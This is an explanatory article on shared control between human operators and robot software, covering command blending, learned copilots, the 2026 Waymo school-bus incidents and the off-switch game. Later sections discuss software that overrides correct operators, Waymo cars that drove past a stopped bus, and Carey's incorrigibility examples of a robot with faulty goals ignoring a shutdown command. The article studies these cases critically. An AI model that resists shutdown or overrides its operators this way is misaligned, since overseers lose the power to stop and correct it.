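The distance to the nearest target is d, and confidence is zero beyond a cut-off distance D. If D is 20 centimetres, the software gives no help at 30 centimetres, and its confidence is 75 percent at 5 centimetres. Dragan and Srinivasa also showed that many older methods are special cases of blending. In a sudden takeover, for example, α jumps from 0 to 1.

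Blending takes very little computation and has worked well in many experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that work on combining commands still often starts with blending.

### When the average is worse than either command

Suppose a small robot is driving towards a pillar one metre wide. The operator steers to pass one metre to the right of the pillar's centre, and the software plans to pass one metre to the left. Either path is safe, but if the two are weighted equally, the robot drives into the middle of the pillar. It hits the pillar at any α between 0.25 and 0.75, so a rule that raises α gradually passes through the dangerous range.

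This happens because blending combines two decisions without checking the resulting action. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) showed that linear blending is a special case of a more general probabilistic method. Linear blending requires that the operator and the software each have a single preferred path, with other paths less likely the further they are from it. A pillar violates this requirement because there are good paths on both sides and none in between. Trautman also proved that linear blending is not generally the best way to balance safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator.

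The more general method calculates each path's probability given both the operator's commands and the machine's plan, then follows the most probable one. Suppose the software assigns 60 percent to the left side and 40 percent to the right, and the operator's push makes it 88 percent likely that she wants to go right. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.35 for the right and 0.60 × 0.12 = 0.07 for the left. The robot goes right, although the software alone would have chosen left. The path through the pillar has a probability near zero, whatever the operator does.

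The same calculation can allow for latency. In Trautman's *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (2015), the operator watches video that is one second old, and her command takes another second to reach the vehicle. The delayed command is weaker evidence of what she wants than a fresh one. If it makes it only 55 percent likely that she wants the right side, the left side scores higher, 0.27 to 0.22.

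This approach depends on how accurately the software models the operator. If the model gives her commands too much weight, the robot will follow mistaken ones, and if it gives them too little, the robot will disregard her orders. Trautman's argument for handling latency this way is also purely mathematical and includes no experiment with real operators.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Another weakness of confidence-based blending is that it delays help. Javdani and colleagues call such methods "predict-then-act" because the software helps only once it has identified one goal. On a crowded table, that may not happen until the operator has nearly finished.

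Their alternative treats the goal as a hidden part of the situation. For each possible goal, the software estimates the cost of an action and of everything that would remain to be done afterwards. It then weights these costs by its belief:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of [P(goal) × cost of the action for that goal]

The software chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. An exact calculation would have to account for all the information that might arrive later, which takes too long for a moving arm. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hindsight optimization, an approximation that assumes the true goal will be known immediately after the next step.

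Suppose a cup and a glass are both 60 centimetres ahead of the gripper, with the cup 20 centimetres to the left and the glass 20 centimetres to the right. The cost function measures the remaining distance in centimetres.

| Next move | Left to cup | Left to glass | Expected cost at 50/50 | Expected cost at 90/10 for the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 10 cm straight ahead | 53.9 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
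| 10 cm towards the cup | 53.2 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.5 |

When the belief is split 50/50 between the two objects, a predict-then-act system waits. Hindsight optimization moves the gripper straight ahead, bringing it more than 9 centimetres closer to both. Of these three moves, heading for the cup becomes best once the belief in the cup passes about 74 percent. If the gripper were already halfway between the two objects, no move would bring it closer to both, so hindsight optimization would also wait for the operator.

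In Javdani and colleagues' system, the robot adds the software's movement to the operator's and recalculates 50 times a second. The software has to infer the goal from the joystick alone, not from the path of the arm. Otherwise, it would count its own movement towards a cup as evidence that the operator wants the cup, and its own help would make it certain of that goal.

The drawback of this shortcut is that the software never moves the arm just to make the operator's next command more informative. It assumes that the goal is about to become clear, so it relies on her to keep steering.

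Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for situations where this method fails. Their program varied the positions of two bottles and the errors of a simulated user, and kept the worst failure for each combination of bottle spacing and user error. Some failures were unsurprising, such as the robot approaching the wrong bottle when the user steered very erratically. But when the bottles stood one behind the other in front of the robot, it never reached the right one, even with a nearly perfect user. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm and traced them to how the software implements the method. A test with a few human participants and a fixed table layout could easily have missed these failures.

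### Faster help that people did not always like

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with confidence-based blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person tried both methods, in an order that varied between people.

The ten participants finished significantly faster and with less joystick movement using hindsight optimization than using blending. They noticed the gain in speed but felt significantly less in control. On average they had a slight preference for blending, although with so few people this could be chance. One participant learned to work faster with hindsight optimization but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

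The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the help let the arm do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the help, apparently because they wanted to approach the object differently. Even so, they tended to finish sooner with the help.

The second task was harder. Participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to switch between three modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and had them try direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy five times each. They analysed results from 22 of the participants.

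Hindsight optimization was again faster than blending and direct teleoperation, and people speared the right bite more often, though the advantage over blending was only just significant. Eight people never needed to switch modes with it. Blending was no better than direct teleoperation on success, time or mode switches. It gave no help 69 percent of the time and took 29 seconds on average to start helping. By then, people had already turned the fork to point down, which was the hardest part.

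This time, participants liked hindsight optimization more than blending, although they still felt less in control with it. People may accept losing some control if the task is hard enough, but the two experiments also used different participants and controls, so difficulty may not be the reason. Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

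The feeding task also showed how help can undo a correction. The software's estimate of the food's position was sometimes slightly wrong. When people tried to move the fork to the right place, the software kept pulling it back to the wrong one. Some people overcame the pull. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the software should detect this kind of struggle and reduce its help.

### Guiding the operator's hand

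Other forms of help don't need to predict a goal. A virtual fixture works like a ruler that guides a pencil. The software splits the operator's command into movement along a planned path and movement away from it, then reduces the second part:

u = movement along the path + c × movement away from it

If c is 0, the instrument can't leave the path, and if c is 1, the fixture has no effect. If a surgeon's hand drifts 3 millimetres to the side while following a planned cut, the instrument drifts only 0.6 millimetres when c is 0.2.

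Surgical robots commonly use virtual fixtures, since the surgeon can often define the path in advance. A rigid fixture is risky if the plan leaves something out, because it resists a deliberate move around an unexpected blood vessel just as it resists drift. Javdani and colleagues add that fixtures usually need a control that can move the robot in many directions at once, which makes them less useful to people who can control only two directions at a time.

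Force feedback pushes on the operator's control instead of changing her command. For example, a handle could push back with 2 newtons for every centimetre it moves away from the planned path. To stay 3 centimetres off the path, the operator has to hold the handle there with 6 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a 600-gram weight. She can feel how far she is from the plan, and she can override it by pushing harder. With blending, she may not notice that her command differs from the plan until the robot moves somewhere unexpected.

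Latency makes force feedback harder to use at a distance. If software on the robot calculates the force, the operator feels it late and may overcorrect. A computer beside the operator could calculate the force without that delay, but it would be using outdated information about the scene.

### Copilots that learn their corrections

An engineer may not be able to list every goal or draw every path. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine addressed this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their "copilot" software learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high score on the task. It receives the operator's command and the machine's state, so it can learn what her commands tend to mean without needing a list of goals.

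The copilot finds all the actions that are good enough and takes the one closest to what the operator asked for, even if another has a higher value. Suppose the values for a drone approaching a landing pad are 10 for a hard left, 9 for a slight left, 2 for straight ahead and 0 for right, and the operator commands straight ahead. If the copilot accepts any action worth at least 80 percent of the best value, only the two left turns qualify, and it chooses the slight left. If it accepts every action, the drone flies straight ahead.

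That threshold sets how much the operator can decide. The score matters just as much, because someone has to define what counts as success. Software that scores only landing will rate an operator as a bad pilot if she avoids the pad because she has seen a child near it.

A copilot needs thousands of hours of training, more than real operators can provide. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, trained theirs in simulation with a stand-in for the human, using less than five minutes of recorded real operation for each task. At each moment, the stand-in finds similar commands in the recording and replays a short stretch of what the person did next, with some random errors. The copilot learns to add a limited correction to these commands.

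The researchers then tested the copilot on a real arm, using parts with less than a millimetre of clearance. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Success rates improved on all three tasks, by up to 30 percent for the nut, and people generally finished faster and reported less workload. When an operator went to pick up a peg, the copilot held the gripper steady above it but let the operator decide when to grasp.

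The simulations show more clearly whom the copilot helps. Sha and colleagues measured progress from 0 to 1, where 1 means the task is complete.

| Simulated operator and task | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in from recordings, nut | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Stand-in from recordings, peg | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Expert, nut | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Expert, peg | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The copilot made the expert slightly worse at inserting pegs, which the expert could already do almost perfectly. Sha and colleagues also assume that people steer the same way with help as without it, but in Javdani and colleagues' experiments, some people stopped steering almost entirely when helped and others resisted the help.

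Diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove random noise from examples, can also correct commands. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), Takuma Yoneda and colleagues trained one on skilled actions. Their software adds some noise to the operator's command, and the network then removes noise until the command resembles one a skilled operator would give.

Suppose skilled drivers pass the pillar at either −1 metre or +1 metre, and the operator steers for +0.3, which would hit it. After a little noise is added to her command, the network will usually move it to +1, the nearest skilled path, and so avoid the collision. But more noise erases more of what she asked for. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres pushes her command past the centre about 16 percent of the time, and the robot may then pass on the left. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the command crosses the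 centre about 38 percent of the time.

Sha and colleagues tested a related diffusion copilot, trained on expert actions. On the nut task, a skilled simulated operator and the copilot each made 0.61 progress alone, but only 0.28 together. This shows that two competent controllers can perform worse together than alone. Sha and colleagues built the copilot as a rival to their own system, and a different design might do better.

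### Letting uncertainty set the machine's share

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, return to a list of goals but use the whole belief to set the machine's share. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

entropy = −(sum over goals of P(goal) × log P(goal)) / log(number of goals)

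Dividing by the logarithm of the number of goals keeps the result between 0 and 1. The machine's share is 1 minus the entropy. For the cup and the glass, this gives:

| Belief in the cup | Entropy | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 82% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 88% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 98% | 0.13 | 87% |
| 99.8% | 0.02 | 98% |

The table also shows the effect of overconfidence. If software overestimates the operator's reliability and becomes 99.8 percent confident when it should be 82 percent confident, it takes 98 percent of the control instead of 31 percent.

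The system then uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. It looks for movements that stay close to the operator's commanded position and to the likely goals, weighted by the two shares. If nothing else limits the movement, the best position is:

entropy × commanded position + (1 − entropy) × average of the goals, weighted by belief

This is linear blending again, but of positions instead of speeds. Here the planner must also stay within speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles, so it can reject an average that would cause a collision.

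Genua and colleagues had twenty people use a game controller and a camera view to pick three items from a container in a set order. An eye tracker helped the software infer which of six items each person wanted. The researchers compared their system with two other predictive controllers. One weighted its help by the distance to every item. The other left the operator in control until the gripper came close to a target specified beforehand.

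| Method | Time per item | Path length | Felt in control (out of 7) | Mental demand (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share set by entropy | 4.4 s | 0.47 m | 5.65 | 1.95 |
| Help near a known target | 11.2 s | 0.84 m | 5.80 | 2.85 |
| Help weighted by distance | 24.7 s | 2.37 m | 3.10 | 4.15 |

The new system was much faster than the controller that helped only near a known target. People felt about equally in control with both, although the machine's average share of control was 68 percent with the new system and 23 percent with the other. Giving the machine more authority therefore doesn't always make people feel less in control. The slowest method may have felt worse because it sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong item, and participants described its behaviour as abrupt.

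The experiment didn't include direct teleoperation, so it can't show how much the system helps compared with no help. Every participant also wanted an item on the software's list, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the operator's goal isn't on the list.

### Steering a pretrained robot model

The machine's part of the blend can now come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained on many recorded tasks to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator correct the model with a game controller while it runs, without retraining it.

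They compared three rules. Under equal blending, the operator and the model each get half of the control while she is steering. Under takeover, she gets all of it. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 × cos θ))

If the operator's and the model's commands point the same way, the model gets 99.8 percent of the control. If they point in opposite directions, it gets 0.2 percent, so the operator can reverse a mistake almost as if she were steering alone. When she lets go of the controls, all three rules return full control to the model.

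Fourteen people put cups on plates and objects in drawers in simulation. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX on a scale from 0 to 100. Times cover only successful attempts.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
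|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 44.8 s | – | – |
| Teleoperation alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 32.2 | 36.2 |

People succeeded roughly twice as often on the real arm with help from a model that almost always failed alone. The model could do parts of the task well once someone had steered it past the point where it went wrong, and on average people steered less than half of the time. Because the model usually failed at these tasks, the results give little evidence about how much a human adds to a model that already works.

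Blending the operator's and the model's commands equally did not help in simulation. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. When the two opposing commands are equally strong, they cancel out and the arm barely moves.

The agreement rule can still fail at the pillar. If the operator steers 45° to the right and the model steers 45° to the left, their commands are at right angles. Each gets half of the control, and the robot drives straight into the pillar. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure and note that the operator can still back the robot out by commanding the direction opposite to the model's.

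Returning control to the model when the operator lets go also needs care over a network, because her commands can stop arriving when the connection fails. In that case, the robot should not continue under the model's control. Zhou and colleagues measured only about 15 milliseconds of latency between the controller and the real arm, so their experiment did not test a lost connection.

### Whether the operator can still prevail

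Software corrects an operator's errors by making the robot do something other than what she commanded. The same correction may prevent an unusual choice she is making on purpose. Whether she can overcome the correction depends partly on the simple arithmetic used to combine her command with the machine's plan.

Suppose the operator and the software each command their maximum speed of 10 centimetres per second, in opposite directions. With linear blending at α = 0.8, her command contributes 2 centimetres per second and the software's contributes 8, so the gripper moves at 6 centimetres per second in the software's direction. At any α above 0.5, she can't reverse it. If the software can instead add a correction of at most 3 centimetres per second, as in a design like Sha and colleagues', the gripper still moves at 7 centimetres per second in her direction. This limit protects her choice even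 if the software calculates a 100% probability that she is wrong, but it also limits how much the software can correct a real slip.

The software can also give the operator more control when her judgement matters most. Javdani and colleagues' system reduces its help as the gripper approaches a likely target, so that people can adjust the final position, though the struggle over the fork shows that this was not always enough. In Zhou and colleagues' real-arm experiment, the model could not reverse the operator's choice to open or close the gripper for five seconds after she made it.

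Alternatively, one party can propose an action and the other evaluate it before the robot does anything, without mixing their commands. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a mathematical framework for this approach, and Casper's request for a key press works the same way. The robot takes only actions that someone chose, and the operator can reject help towards the wrong goal before it moves. But each proposal takes time and attention, so this suits picking up a jar better than keeping a drone steady in the wind. The framework includes the operator's attention because a system needs to respond differently if she is too busy to answer.

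Questionnaires about control can't show whether an operator could overrule the software. A person who wants what the software expects may feel fully in control because she never has to overrule it. A better test would be to have people do something the software doesn't expect, such as grasping a cup by its rim when the software prefers the handle, and measure how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. The simulated task in which people had to work against Zhou and colleagues' model came close to this test and exposed the weakness of equal blending.

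People also differ in how much control they are willing to give up. Zhou and colleagues tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, the help reduced his completion times by 15.5 percent without changing his success rate. But he rated his workload higher with the three kinds of help (36.7 to 44.2) than with teleoperation alone (27.5), and he ranked plain teleoperation first. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some also preferred keeping control to performing as well as possible. The man had no training with the new system and might have come to like it with practice. Until then, a setting that lets him turn the help down would serve him better than a rule tuned to the average participant.

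## Deciding when to follow, question or refuse the operator

If an operator tells a stopped robotaxi that it may drive on while the car's sensors indicate that it should wait, the software cannot average the two as it could two steering commands. It has to follow the instruction, question it or refuse it. The choice depends on whether the operator or the sensors are more likely to be wrong and on how serious a mistake would be.

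### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which under Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The main account of what happened next is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

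Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. It also doesn't say what the operator could see, so the operator may have misjudged a clear image or received a poor one.

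The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suspected two other causes. The operator might not have held a US driver's licence, or a slow connection might have delivered an outdated picture. Both are less likely because the operator was not overseas, where the Waymo operators who need only a foreign licence and those with higher latency work. Even a picture from half a second earlier should also have shown the same stop arms, because the Waymo had already stopped for the bus and several cars had passed by the time the operator answered.

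The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the software asked these separately, it could compare each answer with its own measurements. For example, if the cameras had identified a school bus with near certainty and the operator said it wasn't one, there would be good reason to suspect a mistake. An operator who can't make out the lights also needs a third answer, such as "can't tell".

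The NTSB has since added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed a stopped Austin school bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) mentions no remote operator, so that incident may have had a different cause. The final report could take until 2027 or later. The investigation began in January 2026, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put its length at 12 to 14 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months.

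### How much one "No" should count

A made-up example shows how the software could weigh the operator's answer. Suppose the car's sensor data indicate a 90 percent chance that the signals are active, and the operator answers wrongly 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and the operator wrongly says "No" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and the operator correctly says "No" in 95. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or about 32 percent, are wrong.

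An operator who is right 95 percent of the time can therefore still leave a 32 percent chance that children are boarding a bus with its signals on. The operator's answer has lowered the car's estimate from 90 percent, but not by enough for the car to act on that answer.

How low the chance of active signals must be before the car passes a bus depends on how bad it is to pass wrongly compared with waiting for no reason. If it is 100 times as bad, the car should pass only if the chance is below about 1 percent. A second "No" from an operator who errs just as often but for unrelated reasons reduces the chance to 2.4 percent, which is still too high. A third such answer reduces it to 0.13 percent.

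These results also depend on how accurate the car's own 90 percent estimate is. If the software often mistakes parked buses for loading ones, and the correct figure is 50 percent, one "No" from the operator lowers it to 5 percent and a second lowers it to 0.3 percent. If the software overstates its certainty, it will keep questioning operators who are right.

Other drivers' behavior is evidence too, but software can easily give it too much weight. Suppose a driver passes a bus 90 percent of the time if its signals are off and 20 percent if they are on. If the software treats four passing cars as independent evidence, its estimated probability that the signals are on falls from 90 percent to 2 percent before the operator gives any input. But drivers copy each other, so the later cars add much less evidence than the first. Drivers also break this law often. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted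 by CBS News, mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers around the Austin district's buses before the district reduced them.

### Why a second opinion may add little

The second "No" helped so much because the example assumed that the two operators erred independently, which is unlikely if both see the same poor picture.

Suppose 4 of the 5 percentage points of error come from pictures that mislead everyone, and the remaining point comes from individual slips. A second "No" based on the same picture then reduces the chance of active signals only from 32 to 28 percent. Adding a third or fourth operator would leave it at about 28 percent, because operators can catch one another's slips but can't see anything the picture doesn't show.

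Asking the same operator "Are you sure?" has the same limitation. It can catch a button pressed by mistake, but an operator who has misread the scene will probably misread it again. An operator who was right may also change their answer if they take the question as a sign that the software has better information.

When the car asks a second time, it is better to send new evidence with the question. The car could send a sharper still image instead of video, use another camera, or wait five seconds and send a new picture. It could also ask a more specific question, such as whether the red sign on the side of the bus is extended. The second answer then depends less on whatever was wrong with the first picture, even if the same operator gives it.

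The software should probably get the operator's answer before showing its own estimate. If the screen already shows "stop arm detected, 90 percent", many operators will simply agree, and the software would then count its own estimate twice. Once the operator has answered, showing her any disagreement helps her see where to look. A second operator should likewise answer before seeing the first one's answer.

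### Comparing rules for a doubtful answer

With the same made-up numbers, the rules a designer might choose give very different results. The table shows what happens in 1,000 encounters if the penalty is 100 units for passing wrongly and 1 unit for waiting needlessly.

| Rule | Passes wrongly | Waits needlessly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the first answer | 45 | 5 | 4,505 |
| Pass after two "No" answers about the same picture | 36 | 6 | about 3,600 |
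| Pass after two independent "No" answers | 2.3 | 9.8 | about 235 |
| Pass after three independent "No" answers | 0.1 | 14 | about 26 |
| Wait for the bus to leave, whatever the operator says | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Waiting does better than passing after two independent answers, even though the wait is needless 100 times in 1,000. Asking three operators does better still, but the table doesn't count the operators' time, and independent answers are hard to get. Waiting would be simpler at an ordinary bus stop.

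Waiting does more harm the longer it lasts, but a long wait is a poor reason to drive past a bus that might be loading children. If the bus has broken down, the car could block a lane for an hour, and the harm from waiting might rise from 1 unit to 50. That increase would let the car proceed with a much higher chance of error, about one in three, and one "No" would be enough to meet that limit. The software should instead use the extra time to get better evidence, and the company can send someone to the scene.

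Another common rule is to obey the operator unless the car is about to hit something. Every company that answered Markey said its vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but how much this protects people depends on what the company counts as dangerous. A collision check would not have prevented any of the 45 wrongful passes in the table, because the lane beside a school bus is usually clear when the car sets off.

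The check may also come too late for a child who steps out from in front of the bus. At 20 mph, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 8 metres to stop. If the child appears 5 metres ahead, the car will hit them, however well its sensors work. The law makes drivers wait so that safety doesn't depend on braking in time.

Refusing a command ends the exchange, while a car that waits can keep measuring and may accept the next answer. A car that refuses therefore needs to tell the operator why. A message such as "Stop arm still detected" gives her something to check. If the car just doesn't move, she may send the same command again or look for another way to move it. When a refusal is based on a sensor fault, someone also needs to be able to resolve it, such as a second operator with more authority or a person who can go to the car.

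### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine benefits from letting a human stop it. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide whether to allow it. The robot doesn't know whether the action would be good for her, and switching off has zero value for both of them.

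Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 units and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it isn't, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

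If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one:

value of deferral = 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*

Deferring is better than acting as long as 6 − 10*p* is more than 2, which holds when the human errs less than 40 percent of the time. This standard is very low, but it rises as the robot becomes more confident.

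| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferral | Deferral wins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 6 − 10*p* | 40% |
| 20% | 6 | 8 − 10*p* | 20% |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*p* | 5% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*p* | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the human would make mistakes less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing from deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting.

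The stakes are rarely equal for a physical machine. If the loss in the third row is 100 instead of 10, acting is worth 4.5 and deferral is worth 9.5 − 14.5*p*, so deferral is better if the operator errs less than 34 percent of the time. Even a fairly unreliable operator can therefore be worth consulting before an action that might injure someone. Asking also takes time. If it takes 1 unit of time in the first row, deferral is better only if the operator errs less than 30 percent of the time, instead of 40.

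A single error rate also doesn't show which decisions the operator gets wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a noisy-rational human, who errs less when more is at stake. At β = 0.2, this person wrongly allows or stops an action 45 percent of the time when the stakes are 1 unit, but only 12 percent of the time when they are 10. If operators behave like this, their mistakes on minor matters are a poor guide to how they will handle serious ones. But this applies more to careless errors than to perceptual ones, because an operator who can't see the stop arm won't see it any better when there are children nearby.

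In a follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Tobias Wängberg and colleagues dropped some of the original assumptions about the shape of the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. They showed how to calculate the best action for any combination of the two, though a designer still has to supply the probabilities.

### What obedience costs

In the off-switch game, the human decides once. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, considers a person who gives a series of orders. If she isn't perfectly rational, a robot that uses her orders to infer what she wants can do better than one that carries out each order literally.

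For example, suppose an operator wants a robot arm to put parts in the left of two bins, but presses the wrong button 20 percent of the time. An arm that obeys every order uses the correct bin 80 percent of the time. If it instead follows the majority of her last five orders, its success rate rises to 94 percent, because she rarely makes three or more mistakes in five orders.

But suppose she notices a crack in the left bin before the fifth order and now wants the right one. The obedient arm still does what she wants 80 percent of the time. The other arm does so only 15 percent of the time, because it treats her informed change of mind as a slip. If such changes of mind affect more than about 18 percent of orders, the obedient arm works better overall.

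Milli and colleagues found that performance suffers if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, or if the robot misjudges how rational she is. They also looked for ways a robot could detect that its model is wrong. They suggest a middle ground in which the robot decides for itself when to obey but errs on the side of obedience.

That lean is useful when a robot is overconfident. Suppose an action has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, but the software puts the chance at 5 percent, and the operator errs 10 percent of the time. With gains and losses of 10, the software calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it overrides the operator even though she is much more reliable. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.

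Experience may not correct this mistake. With these numbers, the operator stops the robot 42 percent of the time. If the software still assumes that only 5 percent of its actions are harmful, it has to estimate her error rate at 41 percent to account for so many stops. Every correct stop then raises that estimate and makes the software more likely to ignore her. To avoid this, the software has to learn her error rate from cases where someone else has established the right answer, such as the repeated test scenes an assessor can use.

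### When the software has the wrong priorities

Before January, Waymo's cars had passed school buses even when no operator had given a mistaken answer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again while its signals were still active. Waymo had designed the software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and should drive on.

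That feature had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when a new software version changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus.

An Atlanta incident that September showed the danger. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and past its extended crossing arm, near students who were getting off. NHTSA did not identify the cause at the time.

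In cases like those in the recall, an operator who told the car to stay put would have been right, even though the software would have had a reason to reject that instruction. In January, the operator was wrong and the car was right to stop. A rule that always trusted one over the other would have failed either in January or the previous autumn.

It is also hard to know when such a fault has been fixed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no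 citations since March. NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents. If some of them involved wrong answers from operators, as in January, better software priorities would not have been enough to prevent them.

Ryan Carey described the theoretical version of this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In the off-switch game, the robot accepts being switched off because it learns about which actions are valuable from the human's decision. Carey constructed examples in which a programming error in the robot's goals removes this incentive to obey a shutdown command, even though the robot still calculates correctly from those faulty goals.

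The recall shows a milder form of the same problem, since the software's goal was sensible in general but wrong beside a loading bus. Carey argued that shutting a machine down should depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified part of it works correctly. On a robotaxi, that part could be a separate circuit that applies the brakes when an authorised operator presses stop, without going through the software that predicts traffic. But braking must then be safe nearly everywhere an operator might press stop.

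The off-switch game supports letting software weigh an operator's answer when the software has good evidence and the stakes are modest. Carey's objection is a reason not to let the same calculation decide whether the operator can stop the machine. The calculation favours an override most strongly when the software is most confident, and a faulty model can make the software very confident without good reason.

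### An override at the last moment

Some overrides need much less inference. Many US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) since 2014. The pilot is on board, but as on a remotely operated machine, the software has to decide when to act against a human's command or without one.

The system compares the aircraft's position and speed with a stored map of the terrain, and continually calculates where a hard recovery would take the aircraft. It waits until the pilot has almost no time left to recover, then rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control. The pilot can override the system.

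In 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, and the jet's automatic system pulled it out of the dive. A warning would have been of little use because the pilot could not hear it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

That record is good evidence that a machine can sometimes override a human safely, but it includes only the rescues. A full assessment would also include how often the system pulled up when it shouldn't have and how many aircraft hit the ground despite it. Because an unwanted recovery could be dangerous during low-level or formation flying, the designers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third.

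Waiting until the last moment makes the decision easier in two ways. A pilot who starts a dive towards a mountain from high above may have many good reasons, such as training or attacking a target, but almost none still explain the dive once only an immediate recovery can avoid the ground. The software also doesn't have to infer which target the pilot has chosen, because flying into the ground would serve none of the pilot's likely goals.

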